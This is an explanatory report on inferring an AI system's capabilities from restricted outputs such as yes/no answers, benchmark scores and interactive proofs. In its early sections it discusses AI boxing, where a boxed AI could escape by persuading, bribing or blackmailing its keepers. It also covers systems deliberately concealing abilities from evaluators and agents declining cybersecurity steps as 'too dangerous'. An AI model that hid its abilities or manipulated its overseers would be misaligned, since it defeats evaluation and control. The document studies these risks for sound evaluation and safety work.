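# How Much an Evaluator Can Learn About an AI's Abilities Through a Restricted Output Channel

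## What an output channel is and why someone would narrow it

People who test an AI system rarely see everything it produces. They may have to judge what it can do from a yes or a no, a multiple-choice answer, a short reply, or a few pages of a record that runs to thousands. This problem comes up in theoretical computer science, in the testing of commercial AI models, and in proposals for confining a dangerous AI.

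An AI system might be sealed in a room with no network connection and allowed to answer questions only with yes or no. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether it can factor large numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply together to give a number hundreds of digits long. The evaluator would normally give the system such a number, ask for its factors and check them by multiplying, but the system can't state the factors in a yes/no answer. The evaluator can instead multiply two secret primes, give the system the product and ask whether the hundredth digit of the smaller prime is odd. The evaluator knows the right answer, but a system that guessed would also give it about half the time.

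### Channels and bits

The evaluator is whoever judges the system from what it shows, whether a person, an institution such as a government testing body, or a program that marks answers. A capability is something the system can do when it tries, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. The output channel is everything from the system that reaches the evaluator, which can include more than the designer intended. If the evaluator can see how long the system takes over each answer, the delay is part of the channel. If a question has two possible answers and the system can also decline to answer, it has three possible messages instead of two.

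The unit for measuring a channel comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, set aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and measured the size of the set by its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the binary digit, or bit. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits because together they have 2^N possible states. This report uses "bandwidth" for the same quantity, so a channel that allows M different messages has a bandwidth of log₂ M bits.

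One yes/no answer therefore has a bandwidth of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Ten yes/no answers can come out in 2^10 = 1,024 different ways, so their bandwidth is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A single choice from a list of 1,024 entries also has a bandwidth of 10 bits. The two are interchangeable because the entries can be numbered from 0 to 1,023 and each number written as ten binary digits, with each digit standing for a yes or a no. Ten separate answers have a practical advantage, since the evaluator can choose each question after hearing the last reply, but this doesn't change the bandwidth of the answers.

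Other formats can be measured the same way. A channel that allows only "yes", "no" and "I decline" has a bandwidth of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The bandwidth is 2 bits for a multiple-choice answer with four options, and about 475 bits for a reply of exactly 100 characters drawn from the 26 letters and the space.

All these figures are upper limits. Shannon's example was the teletype machine, which had 32 symbols, each able to carry five bits. A machine sending n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second, but Shannon noted that the actual rate may be lower, depending on the source that feeds the channel. If a system answers yes to every question, it conveys no information over its one-bit channel.

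### Why channels are narrow

One reason to narrow an AI's output channel is safety. Boxing means running an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels, and an oracle is a boxed AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. As Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through what it tells people. A sufficiently skilled system might get its controllers to give it more control through means such as feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail.

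Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a precaution, that at least one of the outputs an AI could produce would lead to the AI's release. Its keepers can guard against this by permitting only a limited list of answers that they have good reason to think harmless. An AI restricted this way is a low-bandwidth oracle, and in the extreme case it can give only a single yes or no. The restriction also limits how much the keepers can learn. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the keepers trust messages of up to five bits but ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, so one permitted message can give them only half of the ten bits they need.

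Many narrow channels in everyday use exist simply because short answers are cheap to grade. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, have long relied on multiple choice because its grading is "objective and easy to automate", in the words of *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Turning an existing exam into a test that a machine can run is mostly a solved problem for multiple choice but is expensive for other formats, according to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), since a proof, an essay or a translation needs a grader. A language model can do the grading, but this usually means paying for a call to a leading model for every mark, and such judges have documented biases, including a preference for longer answers and for answers from their own model family.

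Automatic scoring can reduce a large amount of work to very few bits. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test of an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. The agent makes ten attempts at each of 40 challenges. Each attempt may run to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but its score is a single bit that records whether the agent submitted the correct hidden string. Someone who sees only the 400 scores gets at most 400 bits of information.

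Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold output. A competitor who collects enough of a model's output can train another model on it to copy some of the original's abilities, which is known as distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale distillation campaigns and countermeasures that, on early evidence, have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warned that extracting the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI withholds, can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. By November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* was also presenting such copying as a safety and national security problem. An outside evaluator who uses the same public service as the competitor gets the same reduced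 output.

An evaluator who is allowed to see everything a model produces may not have time to read it. The full record of a model's attempt at a task is called a transcript. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts the reasoning steps, tool calls, intermediate states of the environment and final output as parts of it. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine a run in which an agent had to carry out and write up a machine-learning research project. The agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work, to read all of it, assuming roughly three-quarters of a word per token.

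Pilditch and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, describe a "human attention bottleneck" in which reviewers' time cannot keep up with the length of transcripts and the pace of new models. Dubois and colleagues consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset, so they recommend reading a sample, and only the start and end of some transcripts. In such cases the system has written everything down, but reviewers narrow the channel by reading only part of it.

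### What a narrow channel limits

A limit on output can restrict what the system does to the world, what it computes, and what the evaluator learns. People who talk about "restricting the output" often mean only one of these, and a given rule may affect one without affecting the others.

The limit on computation is the least obvious. Restricting what a language model may write can greatly limit what it can work out, because it does much of its reasoning in text that it writes, whereas a mathematician can still work out what she may not say aloud. The software developer Ronacher writes in a 2026 blog post that reasoning traces "really are just text", and that developers train the model to put its thinking into a scratchpad before it gives its final answer. The model uses this text as its workspace whether or not the evaluator sees it.

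A yes/no rule can mean two different things. If it covers every word the model writes, the model must answer the question about the hundredth digit with no written working, like a person doing long division in their head. If it covers only what the evaluator receives, the model can write as much working as it likes before answering. The bandwidth is one bit per question either way. An evaluator who does not know which rule is in force may mistake a lack of written working for a lack of ability.

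| Arrangement | Effects on the world | Computation | Evidence for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with no workspace | Few | Restricted | At most one bit per question |
| Yes or no, with a workspace that nobody reads | Few | Unrestricted by the rule | At most one bit per question |
| Yes or no as the official answer, with a workspace that the evaluator reads | More, because a person reads long text from the system | Unrestricted by the rule | Potentially a great deal |
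| An agent free to use its tools, with an evaluator who sees only pass or fail | Whatever the tools permit | Unrestricted by the rule | At most one bit per attempt |

Reading the workspace helps the evaluator but weakens the box, because the system may be able to persuade anyone who reads pages of its text. The people guarding a boxed AI therefore cannot ask for more evidence without also giving the system more opportunity to influence them. When an agent is not boxed, reporting only a pass/fail score limits what the evaluator learns without protecting anyone.

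Bandwidth also doesn't measure whether the system is trying. Most ordinary testing relies on the assumption of cooperation, which is that the system is trying and its answers represent its best effort. This assumption can fail for innocent reasons, and a one-bit score is the same whether the system refused a task or was unable to do it. Dubois and colleagues give a cybersecurity example in which the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found cases where the agent had declined to perform key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped making progress halfway through.

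A system might also fail to cooperate deliberately, concealing an ability because its keepers would restrict it if they knew. Armstrong and O'Rourke go further and model the oracle as an agent that gets its highest possible reward for escaping. The people who design a box may well also have to evaluate the system inside it. The assumption is sensible for the design, but it complicates the evaluation, because test scores are usually interpreted as if the system were doing its best.

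### Showing that an ability is present, or absent

An evaluator faces different difficulties when trying to show from narrow answers that a system has an ability than when trying to show that it lacks one.

A correct answer may come from the ability being tested, but it may also come from luck, memory or a hint in the question. The evaluator with the sealed system can deal with memory by choosing primes that appear in no book or database. Luck is still a serious alternative explanation when each answer is only one bit.

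A wrong answer has even more possible causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as evidence of a missing capability, since the model may have slipped while generating the text, the question may have been ambiguous, or the program that extracts the answer may have misread it. Sometimes the marking scheme leaves out what the evaluator wants to know. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* mentions a flight-booking task in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and solved the user's problem, but failed because it had not met the test's specific constraints. An evaluator who saw only the word "fail" would have underestimated the model's ability to handle bookings.

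*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities from absent ones. The right prompt, or a direct intervention on the model's internal processing, will bring out a latent capability, while an absent one requires further training. The two can look identical to an evaluator who sees only a run of wrong yes/no answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* proposes to define a capability as a stable pattern of performance over many similar test items. This is a reasonable way to average out accidents, but it helps much less when the system doesn't cooperate, since a system that consistently hid an ability would also produce a stable pattern of failure.

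Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved results about how much a short answer can convey, how a weak checker can test a much more powerful party, and how many questions it takes to rule out a possibility. Experimenters have restricted what models may write or what evaluators may read and measured the effect. Outside evaluators of commercial models have described the access they were given, and their accounts indicate how narrow the channel is in practice.

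## How much evidence a short answer can carry

Bandwidth measures how many different messages a channel allows, but an evaluator needs to know how far an answer should change their view of what the system can do. A one-bit answer may provide a full bit of evidence about the system's abilities, almost none, or occasionally much more than one bit.

### Limits on the average answer

Shannon's theory measures uncertainty by entropy. The entropy H of an unknown quantity is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. If a system could be at any of 16 equally likely levels of ability, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Write X for the ability and Y for the answer. The mutual information between them is the uncertainty about X before the answer, minus the average uncertainty that remains after it:

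I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X). If the answer Y has m options, its entropy H(Y) is at most log₂ m, and H(Y|X) can't be negative, so I(X;Y) is at most log₂ m. A yes/no answer therefore removes, on average, at most one bit of uncertainty about anything, including the system's ability.

Later processing cannot raise this figure, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If a filter takes a ten-page answer and passes on only "correct" or "incorrect", the evaluator learns at most one bit on average, however good the filter is. A statistician or a stronger AI model cannot use the verdict to recover what the filter left out. But the rule assumes that whoever does the processing has no other information about the system. Someone who knows how a hundred other models handled the same questions can often draw better conclusions from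 the same answers, and shortened benchmarks depend on this.

Researchers who study how computer programs leak secrets had reason to want a different measure, because an attacker often sees one output and gets one guess at the password. An average over many uses may then be irrelevant. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring a leak by how much it raises the chance that one guess is right. He compared two programs with similar mutual information. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the last few bits. For a 32-bit secret, the first leaks about 4.2 bits and the second leaks 5, but the attacker's guess is right slightly more than one time in eight after the first program and about one time in 134 million after the second.

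*Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) gives the formulas. Before any answer, the best guess succeeds with the probability of the likeliest value, max π(x). Afterwards it succeeds with probability

Σ over y of max over x of π(x) C(x,y),

where C(x,y) is the probability of answer y when the true value is x. No C(x,y) exceeds 1, so each term in the sum is at most the original max π(x), and there are m terms. An answer with m options therefore multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most m.

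With 16 equally likely levels, a guess made before any testing is right 1 time in 16. Suppose the evaluator sets a task that every system at level 9 or above completes and every system below level 9 fails. Either result leaves eight possible levels, so the evaluator's best guess is right 1 time in 8, which is the most that any yes/no answer can achieve. If the result matches the system's true level only 90% of the time, the guess is right 90% × 1/8, or about 11%, of the time.

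Alvim and co-authors proved that the same limit holds even if a near miss is good enough or the evaluator can make several guesses. An answer with m options multiplies the evaluator's expected reward by at most m, however good guesses are rewarded, provided the reward is never negative. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls this result the "miracle" theorem.

### When one answer is worth more than its bandwidth

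Both limits apply to averages over all possible answers, so a single answer can exceed them. In the 16-level example, the evaluator could instead set a task that only a level-16 system can complete. The system fails fifteen times in sixteen, and the chance of guessing its level correctly then rises only from 1/16 to 1/15. It succeeds one time in sixteen, and that one-bit answer removes all four bits of uncertainty about its level. The average chance of a correct guess is 15/16 × 1/15 + 1/16 × 1 = 1/8, the same as before, but the mutual information falls from 1 bit to about 0.34 bits.

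Bayes' rule gives the value of a particular answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the answer = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the answer is if the system has the capability than if it doesn't. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good takes the logarithm of this ratio so that independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Good learned the method from Alan Turing, who used it to break codes during the Second World War. Turing used base-10 logarithms and measured evidence in "bans". A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which Good considered about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. One bit, the unit for base 2, is 3.01 decibans.

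An evaluator might start by giving the sealed system a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to factor large numbers, or odds of 1 to 999. If a capable system always answers correctly and an incapable one guesses, a correct answer to one yes/no question is twice as probable from a capable system, so it provides one bit of evidence. It raises the odds to 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. Ten correct answers multiply the original odds by 2^10 = 1,024 and bring the probability to about 51%. Twenty bring it to about 99.9%.

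Ten correct answers out of ten leave the probability that the system can factor at about one half. If one of 1,000 such systems can factor, that system passes the ten-question test, and on average so does about one of the 999 guessers. A pass is therefore about as likely to come from a guesser as from the system that can factor.

The evaluator can also ask for all ten bits at once by having the AI choose from 1,024 equally plausible options. A guesser would be right one time in 1,024, so one correct choice is as strong evidence as ten correct yes/no answers. A full prime factor hundreds of digits long would settle the question, because the chance of guessing it is negligible.

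The same example shows how little the evaluator should expect to learn. Someone who is already 99.9% sure that the system can't factor has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits on the question, so no test, whatever its bandwidth, can remove more than that on average. One yes/no question removes about 0.001 bits on average. Yet a success that only a capable system could produce raises the probability that the system can factor from 1 in 1,000 to 1, which is worth log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The average is still only 0.011 bits because such a success almost never happens. In the other 999 cases, the failure confirms the evaluator's belief and is worth about 0.0014 bits. Narrow tests of unlikely abilities therefore tend to seem uninformative, even though a rare success would provide a lot of evidence.

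Good reports a theorem of Turing's that the expected likelihood ratio in favor of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. For example, a guesser who faces ten yes/no questions earns a ratio of 1,024 one time in 1,024 and a ratio of zero the rest of the time, which averages to 1. So an incapable system can produce evidence of 1,000 to 1 in its favor at most one time in 1,000, whatever the test. This limit holds only if the evaluator has correctly worked out how an incapable system would answer. If the answer has leaked, or the question contains a hint, an incapable system can do better than guess, and the real ratio is lower than the calculated one. Asking the same question ten times doesn't strengthen the evidence, since a system can repeat one lucky guess.

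The starting probability of 1 in 1,000 is a judgment. Good discusses the same difficulty in criminal trials, where the initial probability of guilt depends on whether the court starts from everyone in the world or only from the village where the crime took place. An evaluator who starts at 1 in 10 needs only four correct answers to reach 64%. People who disagree about the starting point can still agree on the weight of the evidence, so a report of a narrow test is more useful if it gives the likelihood ratio as well as the conclusion.

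### What errors cost

Real systems make mistakes even on tasks they can do. If a capable system answers yes/no questions with 90% accuracy and an incapable one guesses, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The expected weight of evidence from a capable system is

0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits per question.

So a 10% error rate nearly halves the expected evidence from each question. Reaching 10 bits of expected evidence now takes about 19 questions instead of 10, and a single wrong answer cancels the evidence from nearly three correct ones.

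Longer answers lose less evidence to errors. If a capable system picks the right option out of 1,024 with the same 90% accuracy, each choice has an expected weight of evidence of about 8.5 bits, compared with 5.3 bits for ten yes/no answers. The single long answer is therefore better evidence about a system that sometimes errs, as long as the system can give it as reliably as each yes/no answer. The two formats are equivalent for a system that never errs.

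The weight of evidence again varies widely around its average. A capable system with 90% accuracy will make at least three mistakes in 19 questions about three times in ten. An evaluator who started at 1 in 1,000 will then assign a probability of 9% or less to the system having the ability, although it does. Good gives a more general result, which Turing derived for evidence whose weight follows a bell curve. A test with an expected weight of 16 decibans, or odds of 40 to 1, has a one in six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans, or about 2.5 to 1, and about one chance in 740 of favoring the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. Good found these results disturbing in their application to radar, and recommended that people who design experiments consider the whole distribution of the evidence as well as its mean.

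All of these figures assume that the system is cooperating.

### Measuring an ability that comes in degrees

Few abilities are simply present or absent. For graded abilities, evaluators have borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. An "item" is one question or task, and the most common version of the theory describes each item with two numbers. The probability that a system with ability θ gets the item right is

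P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success, and a is the item's discrimination, which determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. A system one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a = 1 and 88% of the time when a = 2. The unit is usually the standard deviation of ability across the systems under study.

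Fisher information measures how precisely an evaluator can estimate θ from a result. For one right/wrong item, it equals a²P(1 − P). Its maximum is a²/4, at P = 1/2. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. If a = 1, then 100 items that exactly match the system's ability give a total of 25 and a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

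Items that the system is almost certain to get right are far less useful:

| Chance that the system gets the item right | Information per item (a = 1) | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | about 25,000 |

The table is the same for items the system almost always fails. An item that every system passes doesn't help compare their scores, though a transcript of how each one solved it may still be revealing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the responses of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They discarded every item on which all the models had the same result, because it couldn't distinguish between them. Among the remaining items, discrimination (a) varied about tenfold within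 each benchmark. Since information depends on the square of a, the best items could be roughly a hundred times as informative as the worst.

Even a well-designed test uses only a small part of its bandwidth to measure ability. A hundred right/wrong results can carry at most 100 bits. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a test with a total Fisher information of 25 removes only about ½ log₂ 26, or 2.4 bits, of uncertainty about the system's ability θ. Most of the remaining bits record which borderline items the system happened to pass.

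θ also needs careful interpretation. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that the statistical model itself defines this kind of ability. Two systems with the same percentage of correct answers can get different values of θ if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. That may be a better measure than the percentage, but it is a different one.

### Shortened and adaptive benchmarks

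Since most items on a benchmark add little, an evaluator might ask only the useful ones. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early demonstration in *tinyBenchmarks*, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. They fitted an item response model to the results of AI models that had already taken the whole test. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar statistical properties and took one representative from each. A new AI model answered only these 100 questions, and they used the item response model to predict its results on the rest. The estimates were within about 2 percentage points of the true score on average. For comparison, 100 questions picked at random would give a standard error of about 4.6 points for an AI model that scores 70%.

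A fixed set of questions suits some models better than others. An adaptive test starts with one item, estimates the model's ability from the result, and then picks the unused item that gives the most information about a model at that level. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six language models at between 61 and 94 points in each model's training, using items calibrated on the results of 102 other models. To check whether a short test measured ability beyond its own questions, the paper used it to predict how the model would rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. The figures below show how many places the prediction was off by, on average.

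| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, item response model | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, item response model | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptive items did almost as well as 500 random ones. The second row shows that much of the gain came from using a better scoring method on random samples. Choosing items adaptively had more effect on stability. With 500 items, adaptive scores fluctuated about half as much between successive points in training as scores from either random method. The adaptive test also selected fewer faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

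An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. When Hofmann and colleagues used such a rule, the number of items needed for one model ranged from about 20 early in its training to more than 80 midway through. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical test with a bank of 2,815 items and a target standard error of 0.316. The adaptive version reached the target after about 58 items on average, a fairly modest reduction from the 89 needed with random selection. Most of the 98% drop from the full bank came from accepting a less precise answer, which would also have shortened a test with randomly selected items.

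Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the advantage of adaptive selection shrank as tests got longer. On three of their safety benchmarks, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items the advantage fell to 4 to 21%, and by 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Their items measure tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, which are not quite capabilities, but the same statistics apply.

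These savings stay within the limit on how much information an answer can carry. With a fixed rule for choosing items, an adaptive test of ten right/wrong items can produce at most 1,024 different estimates. The estimates are good because the evaluator already has many other models' results on each item. Those results come from outside the channel, so the answers only have to place the new model among the earlier ones.

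An evaluator can also learn more from each question by recording which wrong option a model chose. Right/wrong scoring discards this information, but a model that knows half of the subject may choose a different wrong option from a model that knows nothing. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analyzed 189 models on 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Recording the chosen option increased the Fisher information per question by 101% on average. Estimates based only on the questions a model got wrong ranked the models almost as the full data did, with a correlation of 0.94. A selection of 41 questions reproduced the full ranking fairly well (a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order).

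Fei and colleagues arrived at the figure of 41 questions using the probability that each model assigned to every option, which carries much more information than a single letter. An evaluator who receives only the letter couldn't count on the same result. Not every commercial service provides complete probabilities, and some of those in the study exposed only the 20 most likely next tokens.

### Close rivals and unfamiliar systems

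*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a small set of questions can reproduce a whole ranking of models well but still fail to distinguish consistently between models of similar performance. Once a set was large enough to separate them, choosing questions at random worked about as well as more sophisticated selection methods.

Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.1, and the evaluator wants this gap to be twice the standard error of the difference. By the standard error formula, the evaluator must then test each model on about 3,200 items with discrimination a = 1, even if their difficulty perfectly matches the model's ability. Only items with higher discrimination would reduce this number, and a benchmark contains a limited number of them. Ten items are enough to tell whether a model is weak, average or strong.

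Unfamiliar systems are a more serious problem for an evaluator who is looking for new abilities. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model could solve all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all its predecessors quickly reaches these items, and the test can no longer measure how far ahead it is. Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) and concluded that no amount of shortening is safe for every benchmark. They warn that newer and more capable models may show different patterns of right and wrong answers from the models used to select the questions. When a model is much stronger than its predecessors, using their results to select questions may have less of an advantage, and random sampling can remain competitive.

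*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that adaptive methods typically need a bank of calibrated items, which may not exist for a new benchmark or for safety-critical tasks. When a method's requirements aren't met, Ling and colleagues advise evaluators to sample more broadly at random, test the unsupported tasks directly, continue the evaluation, or decline to give a result. Random sampling doesn't need earlier results, but it requires many questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, 100 random questions give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,500.

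## Proving an ability with one-bit answers

Tests calibrated on earlier models lose much of their value when a system is far stronger than its predecessors. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they take, offers a way to test such a system without earlier results. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can ask questions, toss coins and check the replies. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these proofs in the 1980s, with two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy or computing power, has more than a low probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

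Soundness holds even against provers that cheat, so a pass is good evidence of an ability even if the system is not cooperating. But a capable system can still fail on purpose, so the methods in this section can show that an ability is present, not that it is absent.

### Two graphs and a secret coin

The standard example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point is joined to two others, but no relabeling turns one into the other. In graphs with thousands of points, such a difference can be very hard to find.

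A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by handing over the relabeling. When the paper appeared, nobody knew of a similarly short document that would always prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. The prover can do it with one-bit answers instead:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels that graph's points at random and sends the scrambled graph to the prover.
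3. The prover replies with one bit to indicate which graph the verifier chose.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the coin toss and rejects the claim if they don't match.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which one the scrambled copy came from. If they are isomorphic, scrambling either graph produces the same results with the same probabilities, so the scrambled copy gives no information about the coin toss. Even a prover with unlimited computing power is then right only half the time, and its chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million.

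The verifier only has to toss coins, relabel points and compare bits, which it can do without being able to tell the graphs apart. It has to keep the coin toss secret, because a prover that saw the result could repeat it as its answer.

The protocol establishes a fact about the graphs, but an evaluator can use the same exchange to test the prover. The evaluator starts with two graphs that are known to differ, so correct answers are evidence only about whether the prover can distinguish them. How strong that evidence is depends heavily on the graphs. Twenty correct answers about the ring and the triangles would show very little, because anyone who can trace the lines can tell them apart.

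### Questions with answers known in advance

The verifier can test an ability it lacks because making a question and its answer together can be much easier than working out the answer from the question. For example, scrambling a graph is easy, but recognizing the scrambled copy may be hard. Multiplying two primes is also much easier than recovering them from the product.

Yung (1990), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power*, imagined that the US National Security Agency had announced an efficient method of factoring. Cryptologists would demand to see the method, and the agency would refuse because it was secret. Yung proposed a statistical test in which the verifier generates random numbers whose factors it knows and checks whether the prover can factor them.

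The test relies on the assumption that provers without the method can factor at most half of the numbers. The verifier accepts a prover who factors at least three-quarters of them. With k numbers, a prover without the method has at most an e^(−k/16) chance of passing, so about 220 numbers reduce the chance to one in a million. The assumption is generous to the prover. If provers without the method could factor only one number in a thousand, two or three successes would be strong evidence that a prover has it.

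### A definition of proving an ability

*Proving Computational Ability* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) gives a more general definition that doesn't assume the task is hard. One of its two conditions on the verifier, non-triviality, requires that at least one possible prover passes every time. This excludes a verifier that rejects every prover, which would never wrongly accept one but could never confirm an ability.

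The second condition, validity, requires that any prover who passes often enough can be used to do the task. Bellare and Goldreich express this with an extractor, a program that solves the task by sending messages to the prover and using the replies. The extractor doesn't need to know how the prover works. If the prover passes with probability p, and p is greater than the test's permitted error κ, the extractor must solve the task in an expected number of steps no greater than

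n^d / (p − κ)

where n is the size of the task and d is a constant. If κ is zero, the extractor may take a thousand times as long with a prover who passes one time in a thousand as with one who always passes. As p approaches κ, the time limit grows without bound, and passing the test implies nothing.

Nobody has to run the extractor. It is an ordinary program with no special powers, so if it and the prover together can solve the task quickly, the ability must come from the prover. In Yung's version, the extractor can also save the prover's state, return to it later and send a different message. A verifier can't do this to a human prover, but a developer can often do so with an AI model by running the model again from the same point.

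Bellare and Goldreich's example uses a one-way permutation, a function f that rearranges the strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to invert. The verifier sends a random string v and asks for the string y that satisfies f(y) = v. It can check the reply by computing f(y), so it doesn't need to know y in advance. The permitted error is zero, even though a guesser will be right one time in 2^n. Zero error is possible because the time limit for such a prover is long enough for the extractor to try every string.

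A prover with limited ability can sometimes pass this test. A prover who can invert one string in ten will pass one time in ten, and the extractor may have to try several random strings before finding one it can invert. Bellare and Goldreich therefore give a second test, in which the verifier sends 2n random strings and the prover must invert all of them. For n = 100, a prover with an independent 90% chance of inverting each string would invert all 200 less than one time in a billion. Bellare and Goldreich prove that any prover with more than a negligible chance of passing gives an extractor that can invert at least one string in any new random batch of the same size.

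Two qualifications also apply to tests of AI systems. The definition concerns tasks drawn from a particular distribution, and this dependence seems inevitable to Bellare and Goldreich. A system that can factor random products of two large primes has not shown that it can factor other kinds of numbers. Passing also doesn't show how the prover did the task. Some one-way permutations have a trapdoor, a secret key that makes them easy to invert, and a prover with the key will pass as easily as one with enormous computing power. From a pass alone, an evaluator couldn't tell whether an AI system had found a new algorithm or used a stolen key.

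### From one bit to the whole answer

The prover in these examples returns a whole string, which a one-bit channel can't carry. The verifier can instead choose y first, compute v = f(y), send v and ask for one bit about y. But the system might be able to find that bit without being able to find y. For example, an evaluator testing whether a sealed system can factor might ask if the last digit of the smaller prime is odd, but the answer is always yes because every large prime is odd. Asking about the hundredth digit is better, though the system might have a shortcut for that digit too.

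Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, found a type of one-bit question that rules out such shortcuts. The verifier has a secret string x and sends the prover f(x) together with a random string r of the same length. The 1s in r mark positions in x, and the prover must say whether x has an odd or even number of 1s at those positions. If x is 1011 and r is 1110, the marked bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is "even".

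Goldreich and Levin wanted such questions for cryptography. They proved that if nobody can efficiently find x from f(x), nobody can efficiently answer the parity questions noticeably better than chance. An evaluator can therefore infer that a system that does answer them noticeably better than chance has, in effect, the ability to find x.

*The Goldreich-Levin Theorem*, a set of notes on the proof, starts with a prover who is always right. If r contains a single 1, the answer is the bit of x at that position, so n such questions reveal all n bits.

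A prover who answers correctly for most random r might still be wrong about those n questions. The extractor can avoid them by asking about a random r and then about the same r with position i flipped. The two questions cover the same positions except for i, so their answers differ exactly when the ith bit of x is 1. If the prover errs on 1% of random questions, this method gets each bit wrong at most 2% of the time. If the prover errs on 25%, the method can be wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing.

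In the full proof, the extractor avoids this problem by guessing some of the answers. It picks a small number of random strings and guesses the parity for each. Adding these strings together in different combinations produces many more strings, whose parities follow from the guesses. The extractor then needs only one answer from the prover in each pair, and it finds each bit of x by majority vote over many pairs. It repeats this for every possible set of guesses. One set must be right, and the extractor identifies it by checking whether the resulting string is x.

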